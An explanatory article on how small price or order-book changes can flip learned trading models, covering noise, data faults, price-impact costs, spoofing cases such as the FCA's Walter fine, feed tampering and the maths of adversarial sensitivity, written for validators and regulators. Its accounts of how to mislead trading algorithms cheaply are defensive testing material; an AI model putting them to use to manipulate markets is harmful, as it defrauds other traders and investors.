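# Small Price Changes That Flip Learned Trading Models, and How to Tell Model Error from Real Information

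## How a learned model turns prices into orders, and what can go wrong

Many trading firms use computer programs to decide what to buy and sell, and many of those programs base their decisions on a statistical model's forecast. A learned trading model is one that a firm has fitted to market data and whose output (a forecast, a class such as "up" or "down", or an action) determines orders. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs on past data come close to what prices did next, so nobody has to write its rules by hand.

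A slight change in the prices or orders that a learned trading model reads can abruptly change its output. The model can also respond to patterns that predict prices but that no human can put into words. An odd output may therefore be an error or a correct response to such a pattern. The firm's validator, who tests models before use, its risk officer, and the public regulator have to tell which it is, usually without having built the model. Here, "supervisor" means any of the three.

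### From the order book to an order

Most exchanges run on a limit order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A buyer who will pay at most $10.00 for a share leaves an order at that price, and it waits until a seller accepts it or the buyer cancels. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Prices move in ticks, the smallest step the exchange allows. Traders count small changes in basis points, each one hundredth of one per cent, so a one-cent tick on a ten-dollar share is worth ten of them. Here is the book for an invented share:

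| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | $10.03 | 200 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 400 |
| Sell (the ask) | $10.01 | 400 |
| Buy (the bid) | $10.00 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 200 |

Someone who wants 600 shares at once buys the 400 offered at $10.01 and another 200 at $10.02. This raises the ask by one tick. The price change that an order causes is called its price impact.

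A model needs numbers to work on, and practitioners call these numbers features. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, boiled the whole book down to one, the size-weighted average price. Multiply each price by the shares waiting there, add up the results, and divide by the total number of shares:

SWA = Σ(price × size) / Σ(size)

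For the book above (before anyone buys those 600 shares), this gives 20,011 / 2,000 = $10.0055. Suppose a trader then adds an order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.98, two ticks below the bid. Nothing trades, and the bid, ask and spread don't change. But the average falls by about 8.5 basis points, to 29,991 / 3,000 = $9.9970, because the new order adds weight to a low price, even though it is an order to buy.

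Order book imbalance, another common feature, moves the other way. A common version is the number of shares on the buy side minus the number on the sell side, divided by the total. The new order raises it from 0 to one third, which most traders would interpret as buying pressure. The order's effect on the model's output therefore depends on which features the firm chose and what weights they received in training.

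Suppose this firm's model uses imbalance. With everything else in the market unchanged, it forecasts that the price will rise over the next ten seconds by 1.6 basis points plus 1.5 times the imbalance. Ordinary code then sends a buy order whenever the forecast exceeds 2 basis points. The forecast is 1.6 before the new order and 2.1 after it, so the firm buys. The margin is the distance between the forecast and the threshold, which was 0.4 basis points before the new order. That order never traded, but it raised the forecast by 0.5 basis points, more than the margin.

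Real models have the same structure but far more inputs. Goldblum and colleagues gave theirs 6,000 averages for each forecast, one for every hundredth of a second over sixty seconds of the order book. The output was one of three classes: up by more than a threshold, down by more than a threshold, or neither. For *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) studied the algorithms of several proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. The firms' models tended to have hundreds of features, if not thousands. Many features measured the same quantity over different windows, such as imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds.

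The AFM also found that programmers had hard-coded the rules for sending, amending or cancelling orders after a forecast. None of those firms used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which action to take, replacing those rules too. That may be changing. In the AFM's survey of the wider Dutch sector in the first half of 2025, published in *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), 13 of the roughly 45 firms that used machine learning reported some reinforcement learning, though the figure covers all uses, not just trading.

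A model's orders pass through pre-trade controls before they reach the exchange. These are automatic limits, such as a cap on order size or a band of permitted prices, that block an order or raise an alert. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a body run by market firms, stresses in *AI in Trading* (2026) that these controls sit outside the AI layer. They limit the damage a model can do, but a wrong order of ordinary size at an ordinary price still passes through them.

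### Forecasting prices, executing orders, and how many firms do either

Trading firms use learned models for two jobs, predicting prices and executing orders. A price forecast prompts an order that would otherwise not exist. Execution begins after the decision to trade. For example, once a pension fund has decided to buy two million shares, an algorithm splits the order and routes the pieces to keep the price impact small. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes brokers using models for routing and splitting, and market makers (firms that continuously quote both a buying and a selling price) using them to forecast short-term prices and order flow. A bad execution model makes a planned trade more expensive, while a bad prediction model causes trades that nobody wanted. The two jobs can overlap, because an execution algorithm may use a learned forecast of price and volume while ordinary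 code splits the order. FMSB's members mention this kind of arrangement most often.

Models of this kind are very common among Dutch proprietary traders. In the 2025 survey, 26 of 36 used AI or planned to within a year. Of those 26, 65% used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predict prices. In older data from four large firms, 80% to 100% of algorithms for shares and futures relied on machine learning, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*.

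In the EU, by contrast, *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), counted 836 uses of AI among some 730 firms, but only ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Asset managers elsewhere seem just as cautious. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 55% of managers used AI in at least one investment process, but AI was barely used to execute trades.

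I don't think these figures conflict.

ESMA's respondents were mostly investment managers and investment firms, at least 63% of them had fewer than 50 staff, and only eight were Dutch. The wording of the question also matters. The AFM noticed that a firm might answer no when asked whether it uses machine learning in trading, but yes when asked whether its algorithms take any parameter from a machine-learning model. Learned models seem to be rare across financial firms in general but routine among the specialists who trade fastest. None of these surveys measures what share of trading volume depends on learned models.

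### Four explanations for one sudden change

A perturbation is any change to the prices or orders that a model reads. Most perturbations are noise, meaning price variation that carries no lasting information about value and that nobody aims at the model. For example, a fund sells shares to pay its pensioners, and the price dips and then recovers. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody has chosen to change the model's output as much as possible for its size. It moves the output much further than noise of the same size because all its parts push in the same direction. People can have honest reasons for creating one. Goldblum and colleagues, for example, propose that firms attack their own models before deployment to find instabilities that historical data would never reveal.

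Model error is an output that comes from faulty data, faulty code, a chance pattern in the training data or a change in the market, rather than from genuine information. Genuine information is any pattern in the data that continues to predict prices on untouched data, whether or not anyone can explain it.

When a live model suddenly changes its output, a supervisor has four explanations to consider: bad data, a fault in the model, a deliberate attempt to mislead it, and real news reaching prices. These can look alike, as an invented example shows. At 10:42, a model trading a mid-sized manufacturer's shares switches from "hold" to "sell". The risk officer sees its forecast drop from +0.3 to −2.4 basis points within a second, past the selling threshold of −2. The model sends twelve sell orders in half a minute and the price slips by three ticks, but no news headline has appeared.

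Perhaps the data feed stopped relaying new buy orders, so the buy side of the book looked empty. Or the firm may have retrained the model overnight in a way that gave one feature far too much weight, and that feature first moved that morning at 10:42. A trader may also have placed large sell orders just above the ask and cancelled them five seconds later. This is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give a false picture of supply or demand, and the United States banned it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Or a few investors may be selling because they have worked out from public signs that a big customer is about to drop the manufacturer.

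The fall in price looks like evidence for the last explanation, but the firm's own twelve orders may have caused it, in which case the forecast appears correct because the firm acted on it. FMSB describes this problem in a case study of automated market makers, where a model treats a short-term price movement as a signal when its own trading is driving the movement, and then trades faster.

Checking the data does not expose the spoofer either, because the misleading orders really were in the book and the feed reported them correctly. Goldblum and colleagues point out that honest and malicious traders receive identical data from the exchange, and that anyone can alter the book by placing orders. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about finance in general, where adversaries often work through legitimate channels and don't need to break into any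 system.

More than one of these explanations can also apply at the same time. In a survey by the market-data vendor Exegy and the research firm Acuiti, reported by Finance Magnates, almost three-quarters of respondents had experienced strain on their market data during very volatile periods, and 20% had no backup. Exegy has an interest in that finding, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that feeds are most likely to fail when real news is arriving.

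These categories overlapped in April 2025, when a false post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. The AFM reports that the S&P 500 swung from −4.7% to +3.4% within minutes, before the White House denied the rumour. A model that bought during the rise had accurate data and working code, and its trade was right for a few minutes, because the price rise was real even though the post was false. The AFM treats the episode as a feedback loop among trading models, but does not estimate how much of the swing came from algorithms.

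### Why opacity makes this hard

If a human trader had sold at 10:42, the risk officer could have asked why. Had the trader said, "I heard that their biggest customer is leaving," the officer could have checked whether that was true and whether the trader had grounds to think so. A forecast computed from 6,000 price points may have no equivalent reason behind it, so the officer could inspect every weight and input and still find no claim about the outside world to check.

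The AFM observed in 2023 that firms can include a feature in a model without understanding why it has predictive value. A quantity such as imbalance might enter ten combinations with other features, so the effect of a change in it is hard to foresee, and spoofing could go unnoticed for longer.

Many firms told the AFM that this did not much worry them. They thought an algorithm should be judged by its orders and trades, however it arrived at them. FMSB similarly argues that explanation will run into practical limits as models grow more complex, and that a firm can always compare a forecast with what the price then did. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to have caused disorderly trading, somebody has to explain its behaviour before anyone can judge whether it was legitimate.

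Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a slow way to tell whether a model works. In tests by Goldblum and colleagues, the best model picked the right one of three classes 37.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they note that profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. At that rate, it takes more than 600 independent forecasts for the model's record to be two standard errors better than guessing. The comparison is a good way to evaluate a month of trading, but at 10:42 the risk officer has only one forecast. Its outcome would be weak evidence either way, because the model is wrong more often than it is right even when it works. Testing a pattern on data that its builders never used can show whether it predicts, even if nobody can explain it, but that testing should happen before deployment.

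### Who can see what

The first supervisor is the firm itself. European rules require algorithmic trading firms to assess their systems, algorithms and controls every year and write a validation report, and the AFM asks some firms and banks to submit theirs. How well firms do this varies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, found weaknesses including uneven technical knowledge in compliance teams and under-resourced surveillance, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

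The firm's validator and risk officer can inspect the model, its inputs, its version history and every order the firm sent. They see only what the exchange publishes about everyone else's trading. In a book like the one above, that is the total number of shares at each price, which may combine many traders' orders and doesn't identify the traders. If 8,000 shares appear on the selling side and disappear five seconds later, the firm cannot tell whether one trader withdrew them or forty did.

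The exchange knows which member sent each order on its own venue. Its duties include operating circuit breakers, which the AFM describes as mechanisms that suspend or restrict trading when prices move unexpectedly. A regulator can demand order records from several exchanges and compare them, which matters when someone places misleading orders on one venue and profits on another. But neither can observe the model as it runs. The regulator knows about the model mostly from the firm's own documents, and the exchange sees only the model's orders.

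For the manufacturer's shares at 10:42, the firm can check its feed and its overnight retraining within minutes. If both are sound, the remaining explanations are spoofing and real news, and the firm lacks the records to tell which it was. The exchange has those records and can find the trader who placed and cancelled the sell orders. Only the firm can determine whether those orders moved the forecast, by rerunning the model without them.

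## Choosing which price changes to test

Before deployment, a firm can also run the basic test of sensitivity, in which a validator changes some of the prices or orders in a stretch of real market data and compares the model's decisions on the original and altered versions. The result depends heavily on which changes the validator allows. Almost any model will change its output if the validator halves every price, and almost any model will pass if prices change by a millionth, so neither test reveals much.

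The validator needs a list of price changes that could really happen, with a size for each. Sorting them by cause helps, because the cause limits how large a change can be. The causes are ordinary noise, data faults, and other people, who either place real orders or tamper with the data feed. The spread and the tick set the size of the most common noise. A data fault can be as large as the firm's own checks let through. Someone who trades to move a price needs money and may risk prosecution.

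Whatever the cause, the validator should change the raw prices and orders, not the features computed from them. In the invented book above, the new order at $9.98 lowered the size-weighted average and raised the imbalance. A test that lowered the average but left the imbalance at 0 would test a different event, perhaps one that no trader could cause.

How long a price change lasts matters as well as its size. The models that Goldblum and colleagues built take a snapshot of the order book every ten milliseconds, so a quote that lasts half a millisecond has about a one in twenty chance of reaching them. A model that recalculates at every update would receive it every time.

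### Ordinary noise

Some noise in the last traded price is bid-ask bounce, which occurs when ordinary trades switch between the bid and the ask. Suppose the bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.01. If one investor buys at $10.01 and the next sells at $10.00, the last traded price falls by a cent, or ten basis points. The bounce is the size of the spread, so on a $100 share with a one-cent spread it is only one basis point. Because a fall tends to follow a rise, the bounce can also look like a predictive pattern.

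A model that uses the midpoint between bid and ask avoids the bid-ask bounce, but the midpoint is also noisy. If a trade takes the last shares offered at $10.01, the ask rises to $10.02 and the midpoint by half a tick, or five basis points. Often another seller offers shares at $10.01 almost immediately, and the midpoint drops back.

Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, measured these flickers in eight heavily traded US shares, most of which nearly always had a spread of one tick. When the spread widened for less than a millisecond, a trade at the vanished price had preceded the widening in 86% to 99% of cases. The old price then returned in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the share. In most of the others, the bid followed the ask upwards and completed a real one-tick move. A model that uses only the midpoint therefore cannot distinguish noise from the first half of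 a real move when the first half-tick change occurs, so the validator should test both.

Over slightly longer periods, competition between traders adds to the noise. *High-Frequency Quoting* (2018) finds that within a second, bids and offers in US shares vary more than long-term fundamentals would imply, and attributes this mainly to traders repeatedly undercutting one another.

### Stale, missing and wrong data

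Some of the half-tick moves in market data never happened on any exchange. A US share trades on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central processor combines their quotes, which arrive with slightly different delays, into one national best bid and ask. Lee gives the example of a share quoted at $20.00 to $20.01. A trader takes the last shares on offer at $20.01 on one exchange while someone bids $20.01 on another. If the new bid reaches the processor first, the feed shows a bid equal to the ask until the other update arrives 0.6 milliseconds later and moves the ask to $20.02. The feed therefore records two rises of half a cent, or 2.5 basis points each, although the price rose only once, by a cent.

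These false states made up about half of all changes in the national quotes for such shares, and they typically lasted 0.4 to 0.7 milliseconds. On the day in May 2017 that Lee examined most closely, 96% of Intel's price moves passed through one. When Lee rebuilt the quotes from each exchange's own timestamps, the number of false states fell by 20% to 48%, and they lasted about a quarter of a millisecond. The data are from 2016 and 2017, so a firm should measure the delays in its own feeds instead of copying these figures.

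A fault this small can still distort a model during training. Lee used the raw feed to fit a Hawkes model, a standard statistical model in which each price change makes another more likely soon afterwards. The fitted model implied that prices would continue in the same direction almost three times as far as they did. A validator who tests such a model on the same feed may miss this error, because the test data contain the same false moves.

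Larger faults can begin at the exchange, the central processor, a data vendor or the firm itself. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes anomalies as common in high-frequency data and lists software bugs and mistaken transaction requests among the causes. Neither the tick nor the spread limits the size of these faults. Some firms filter out abnormal changes before they reach the model, and these filters are often the only limit.

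The error in a stale price depends on how long the feed has been frozen. If a share's price typically moves by about 2% in a day and behaves like a random walk over a trading day of six and a half hours, it typically moves by 1.3 basis points in a second, 10 in a minute and 23 in five minutes. A feed frozen for one of those periods will be wrong by about the corresponding amount, and by more on a turbulent day.

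Missing data can do more harm than a stale price. In the last section's invented model, a single dropped connection can remove the sell side of the book from the feed. The imbalance then goes from 0 to 1 and raises the forecast from 1.6 to 3.1 basis points, well past the buying threshold of 2. This is the largest change that imbalance can cause in that model.

The size of a price error is harder to estimate, since a misplaced decimal point can turn $10 into $100. A filter should catch an error that large, so it is more useful to test one just small enough to get through. If the firm discards any price that differs by more than 1% from the previous one, the validator should test a change of 0.9%.

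### What it costs to move a price by trading

Anyone with enough money can move a price by buying or selling. The usual estimate of how much they need comes from the square-root impact law:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the amount traded, V is the market's total daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility, and Y is a number close to 1. The law applies to a metaorder, which is a full purchase or sale that a trader splits into smaller orders.

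Suppose Y is 1, daily volatility is 2% and the share's daily volume is $1 billion. To move the price by 0.02%, a trader needs √(Q / V) to equal 0.02% / 2%, or 0.01. Squaring this shows that Q is 0.01% of daily volume, or $100,000.

Because of the square root, moving the price twice as far takes four times as much trading. Moving the price takes less trading in a quieter market. In a share that trades only $10 million a day, the same $100,000 is 1% of the volume, and the formula gives a move of 0.2%, ten times as large.

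The trader spends $100,000 but owns the shares afterwards. If the price climbs along the square-root curve while they buy, their average purchase price exceeds the starting price by two thirds of the final move. This adds about $13 to the total, before fees, the spread and the cost of selling again. The main deterrents to such trading are the risk of holding the shares and the chance of getting caught.

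The evidence for the formula is unusually good for finance. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 stock samples, impact grew with order size raised to an average power of 0.489, close to the square root's 0.5. They then ran the same estimate on simulated prices that followed the square root exactly and again got 0.489, with almost as much scatter between stocks. So the small gap from 0.5 seems to come from the estimation method. Earlier studies, mostly using one institution's private records, had reported powers between 0.4 and 0.7.

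A smaller study of Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), estimated from 1,012 reconstructed orders that impact grows with order size to the power of 0.50. The interval, 0.32 to 0.66, is wide but rules out impact proportional to size.

The value of Y is less certain than the square root. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across individual traders. Those values would change the $100,000 to about $141,000 and $44,000 respectively. (They measure volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, so the 2% would have to mean the same thing.)

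Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. Some economic theories say that prices rise when people buy because the buyers may know something. A person who trades only to mislead a model has no such information, and so needs what *Impact is not just volatility* (2019) calls mechanical impact, the part that remains when a trade carries no information. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, offer some evidence that this part is large. They shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data to create artificial metaorders that no single trader had planned, and these had the same average impact as real ones.

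A newer dispute matters more directly for a manipulator. Bonart has proposed that the square root follows from the unpredictability of prices, because the market adapts to each participant's regular trading and so the participant's impact builds up like a random walk. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that unpredictability determines how widely the effects of orders vary, not their average. They add that, on one reading of Bonart's argument, an isolated order should not obey the law, because the market has had no chance to adapt to it. A manipulator's single burst of trading might well be isolated in this sense. They say that isolated orders from their own hedge fund, Capital Fund Management, do seem to obey the law, but that they need to look at this again.

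### Why the formula is unreliable for small orders

The $100,000 order is 0.01% of daily volume. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) found that the square-root rule works fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below 0.1%, impact was closer to proportional to order size, and below about 0.01% it stopped shrinking as orders got smaller. The paper's explanation is that investors often buy the same share on the same day, so a tiny order appears to have caused a rise that was mostly due to larger ones. On days when the data contained only one order in a share, the square-root rule fitted almost perfectly.

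*Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018), which studied about 8 million institutional orders, also found that impact is roughly proportional to order size below 0.1% of daily volume. This would make small moves more expensive than under the square-root formula. In the example, the formula gives a move of 0.063% for an order of $1 million, or 0.1% of daily volume. If impact falls in a straight line from there to zero, a move of 0.02% needs an order of about $316,000.

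But the same paper gives a reason to keep the lower figure. It finds that impact changes from proportional to square-root when an order exceeds, on average, about 0.3% of the volume traded while it runs. A market that trades $1 billion a day trades about $2.6 million a minute, so a $100,000 order filled in one minute is about 4% of that minute's volume. That is well above 0.3%, so the square root should still apply, although the threshold is higher for faster orders and the median order in the data took 35 minutes.

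A wider problem is that most of this research leaves out very fast orders. Sato and Kanazawa fitted the square-root law only to metaorders that took more than 60 seconds, and *Co-impact* excluded any under two minutes. Maitrier and colleagues found that single orders also follow the law, but only after the market has had time to absorb them. A model that forecasts the next ten seconds may act before then.

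The law also describes an average, and individual results vary widely around it. In *Co-impact*, the best-fitting version of the formula explained about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes.

For a share that trades $1 billion a day, a reasonable estimate of the trading needed to move the price by 0.02% is about $100,000 to $300,000. The lower figure is safer for deciding whether a change is cheap enough to test.

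### The tick limit

The formula can also give price changes that cannot appear on an exchange. On a $9 share, 0.02% is 0.18 cents. If the tick is one cent, nobody can post an order at $9.0018, and no trade at a quoted price can show the change. (Some trades that brokers match privately do take place at fractions of a cent.)

An average rise of 0.18 cents is still possible if 18 orders in a hundred raise the price by one cent and the other 82 leave it unchanged. Maitrier and colleagues report that in the most liquid Tokyo shares, the volume waiting at the best price is typically about 0.01% of daily volume, which is $100,000 in the example. An order slightly smaller than that would leave the price unchanged, while a slightly larger one would move it by a whole tick.

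One tick on a $9 share is 0.11% of its price, and by the formula, moving the price that much takes about $3.1 million of trading. This is 0.31% of daily volume, which is within the range where the evidence is good. One tick on a $50 share is exactly 0.02%, and on more expensive shares the tick size doesn't prevent a move that small.

The tick-size limit applies to quoted prices, not to every value computed from them. The midpoint can move by half a tick, and the size-weighted average can move by any amount because it also depends on the number of waiting shares. But if the model takes quoted prices as input, a test that adds 0.18 cents to each of them uses data that trading could never produce. If the model's decision changes in such a test, that may still be worth knowing, but only as evidence of how the model responds to tampered data.

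Tick sizes can also change. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a smaller tick for shares whose spread stays at one cent, but according to Lee the change had not taken effect by October 2026. When it does, validators will need to recalculate these limits.

### Orders that never trade

Changing a model's inputs can cost much less than moving the price. The impact law doesn't cover an order that never trades, like the one for 1,000 shares at $9.98, so a validator has to measure its size another way.

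Goldblum and colleagues measure an attack in three ways. Cost is the change in the total value of the attacker's holdings from the start of the attack to the end. Capital required is what the attacker would pay if every order traded. Relative size is the number of shares added divided by the number already waiting in the book. For example, an order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.98, added to a book holding 2,000 shares, requires $9,980 in capital and has a relative size of 50%. Its cost is zero if it never trades. If it does trade, the cost depends on how the share price then moves.

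The order book also limits the possible changes. Goldblum and colleagues let their simulated attacker add shares only at the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, because analysts usually discard orders beyond them. The size-weighted average price must therefore stay between the lowest and highest of those prices.

Nehemya and colleagues doubt that this method would work outside thinly traded shares, since the book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive. Goldblum and colleagues did test it on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, which are widely traded, though they chose these stocks because they were volatile relative to the number of shares waiting in the book. The concern about speed is still fair, and a validator can address it by delaying the added orders in the test by as long as a real trader would need.

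### Two cases of misled algorithms

Traders have profited from the predictable reactions of other firms' algorithms, and two such cases led to official decisions. The first concerned Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how its algorithm responded to certain trades in Oslo-listed shares. TradeWinds reported their profit as $50,000.

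A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. They won on appeal, and won again by three votes to two when prosecutors took the case to Norway's Supreme Court. The court decided that they had acted in full transparency, and took into account expert opinion that this was accepted practice. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* notes that the shares had low trading volumes. Under the impact law, the prices of such shares take the least money to move.

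By contrast, the FCA fined Paul Walter, a bond trader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, £60,090. Its *Final Notice* (2017) describes twelve occasions in July and August 2014 on which his quotes for Dutch government bonds gave the impression that he wanted to buy when he wanted to sell, or the reverse. He knew that some firms' algorithms followed the best quotes, and he traded with those firms at the prices his quotes had led them to. This made €22,000 for his trading book.

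The notice lists prices for several of these trades, which show how large a misleading change can be in practice. On 3 July 2014, the other firms raised their bids by between 0.7 and 2.9 basis points just before he sold to them. These changes are about the size of the 0.02% move in the worked example, and a bank's risk officer could easily have mistaken any one of them for noise. The FCA says the trading platform's anonymity would have made the pattern particularly hard for the other firms to detect.

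Both cases involved simple systems that seem to have followed fixed rules. Walter's targets were tracking the best quote, and Information Age reports that Larsen called Timber Hill's system "fairly obvious". The cases show that people will look for an algorithm's weaknesses and exploit them for fairly small sums. They do not show how easily someone could mislead a learned model, whose reactions may be much harder to work out from outside.

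The law on misleading orders differs between countries. The American ban on spoofing depends on whether the trader intended to cancel. The UK's FCA accepted that Walter had not intended to commit market abuse, but found that he should have realised that his behaviour amounted to it. His quotes were abusive because they gave a false impression of price, supply or demand. Articles 12 and 15 of the Market Abuse Regulation have since replaced the provision the FCA applied (Kingsley Napley, 2018).

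A validator shouldn't exclude a price change from testing because it would be illegal to cause it. Spoofing is illegal, and people still do it. The Norwegian judgment also suggests that some trading that exploits an algorithm may be lawful, and the firm loses the same money whether or not the trading is legal.

### Tampering with the feed

Someone who alters the data on its way to the model doesn't need to trade. Nehemya and colleagues consider three possible attackers: an intruder who intercepts the data passing from a broker to one trading firm, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has broken into an honest broker's systems. The first would affect one firm, and the other two could affect every firm that takes its data from that broker.

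An attacker who can show the model a price at which nobody traded is not limited by the tick size or the impact law. The main limit is detection. Nehemya and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the changes small enough to resemble normal price movements, because the firm may be filtering out anomalies. They report that such changes fooled three models of their own.

How realistic it is to tamper with a price feed depends on where the firm gets its data. The tested models received one price record a minute through a broker. A firm that takes its data directly from the exchange has no broker in between. A firm with two independent feeds can compare them to detect tampering with one, but the comparison won't reveal a misleading order in the real order book, because that order appears in both feeds.

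Unless otherwise noted, the table uses a $10 share with a one-cent tick, a one-cent spread, 2% daily volatility and $1 billion of daily trading.

| Perturbation | Size | How realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bid-ask bounce in the last traded price | One spread: 10 basis points | Constant in ordinary trading |
| Flicker in the midpoint | Half a tick: 5 basis points, often for under a millisecond | Routine in shares with a one-tick spread |
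| Exchange feeds out of step | Half a tick, for about half a millisecond | Routine in the combined US feed in 2016–17; depends on the firm's feeds |
| Stale price | Typically 1.3 basis points after a second, 10 after a minute | Plausible, and worse in turbulent markets |
| One side of the book missing | Imbalance goes to +1 or −1 | Plausible after a lost connection |
| Wrong price | Anything that the firm's filters let through | Plausible; test just inside the filter's limit |
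| Trading to move the price by one tick | 10 basis points, for about $2.5 million of trading | Possible but expensive; much cheaper in thinly traded shares |
| Orders that never trade | 8.5 basis points in the size-weighted average, for $9,980 of capital, in the invented book of 2,000 shares | Cheap but often illegal; misleading quotes moved rule-based algorithms by up to 2.9 basis points in the Walter case |
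| Change of 0.02% in a quoted price | 0.2 cents, less than one tick | Impossible through orders; possible only in a faulty or altered feed |
| Tampering with the feed | Anything that filters and comparison with a second feed would miss | Requires a break-in or a dishonest supplier |

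## Measuring how small a change alters the model's decision

After listing realistic price changes, a validator measures how large each one must be to change the model's decision. The required size depends on the direction of the change, so a model can keep its decision under thousands of random changes and then reverse it under a deliberately chosen change that is no larger.

### Why noise cancels out and chosen changes add up

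The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The firm buys if the score is above a threshold. If a perturbation moves each input by at most ε, an input with weight w can move the score by at most ε × |w|, where |w| is the weight without its sign.

The total effect depends on whether these small shifts cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of them do, and the typical shift in the score (its standard deviation) is:

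ε‖w‖₂ = ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

If somebody instead chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the shift is:

ε‖w‖₁ = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Suppose a model has 100 inputs, every weight is 0.1 in size, and the score is 0.5 away from the threshold. Then ‖w‖₂ is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 10. If ε is 0.1, random changes typically shift the score by 0.1, so flipping the decision takes a shift of five standard deviations. This happens only if at least 75 of the 100 inputs push the score towards the threshold. The probability is about 3 in 10 million, the same as getting 75 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The chosen change shifts the score by 1.0, twice the margin, so it always flips the decision.

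A chosen change half as large would bring the score to the threshold. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the smallest change per input that can reach the threshold is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, here 0.05. This ratio is also a fair way to compare models, because doubling all the scores and the threshold doubles the margin but leaves the ratio the same.

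The argument that many tiny changes add up goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the model, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

The gap between noise and chosen changes grows with the number of inputs. If all the weights are the same size, the gap is the square root of the number of inputs, or 10 for 100 inputs and about 77 for the 6,000 inputs in the models that Goldblum and colleagues built. If the weights are drawn at random, the result of Franceschi and colleagues gives a gap of about 62 for 6,000 inputs. If one weight is much larger than all the others, the gap almost disappears. Franceschi and colleagues also found that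 their predictions closely matched the behaviour of a large image-recognition network.

Market noise is rarely independent across inputs, because one event can move many of them together. If all 100 weights in the example are positive and a single large trade raises every input by 0.1, ordinary noise shifts the score by the full 1.0. If half the weights are negative, the same trade has no effect on the score. The validator should therefore test random changes taken from recorded market noise, which preserves these correlations, as well as changes generated independently for each input.

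Someone trying to mislead the model usually can't control every input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases between full control and random noise. If an attacker can only combine m randomly selected patterns of change to d inputs, the smallest change that flips the decision is about √(d/m) times as large, in Euclidean length, as it would be with full control. With 6,000 inputs and 60 patterns, that is about ten times as large. Random noise would have to be about 77 times as large, so even this limited control is a big advantage.

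### Changing a price is different from changing a return

Many models take returns as inputs instead of prices. A log return is the logarithm of one price minus the logarithm of the previous price, which for small moves is almost equal to the percentage change. A validator who treats each return as a separate input will get the wrong answer, because every price in the window except the first and last is used to compute two returns.

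If one recorded price is a basis point too high, the return leading up to it is a basis point too high and the next return is a basis point too low. Write w(t) for the weight on the return that ends at time t. For each basis point of error in that price, the score moves by:

w(t) − w(t+1)

This difference is zero when all the weights are equal. The returns then add up to the total move between the first price and the last, so the model responds only to those two prices. If the weights differ from each return to the next, the model responds to every price.

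Bid-ask bounce puts the last traded price of a $100 share with a one-cent spread half a basis point above or below the midpoint. The table compares three invented linear models that each read 100 returns and forecast the next move in basis points. The first column of results assumes each price is too high or too low at random, and the second assumes someone has chosen the worst combination of these errors.

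| Weights on the 100 returns | Typical shift from random errors | Worst shift from chosen errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.1 | 0.07 basis points | 0.1 basis points |
| Fading evenly, from 0.2 for the latest return to almost nothing for the oldest | 0.1 basis points | 0.2 basis points |
| Alternating between 0.1 and −0.1 | 1.0 basis points | 10 basis points |

The absolute values of the weights add up to about 10 in all three models, so a test on returns alone would show them to be about equally sensitive to the worst change. When the change is measured in prices instead, the third model is a hundred times as sensitive as the first.

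A test on returns also permits much larger changes in price than the change to each return suggests. If the validator raises each of 100 returns by half a basis point, the last price ends up 50 basis points too high relative to the first.

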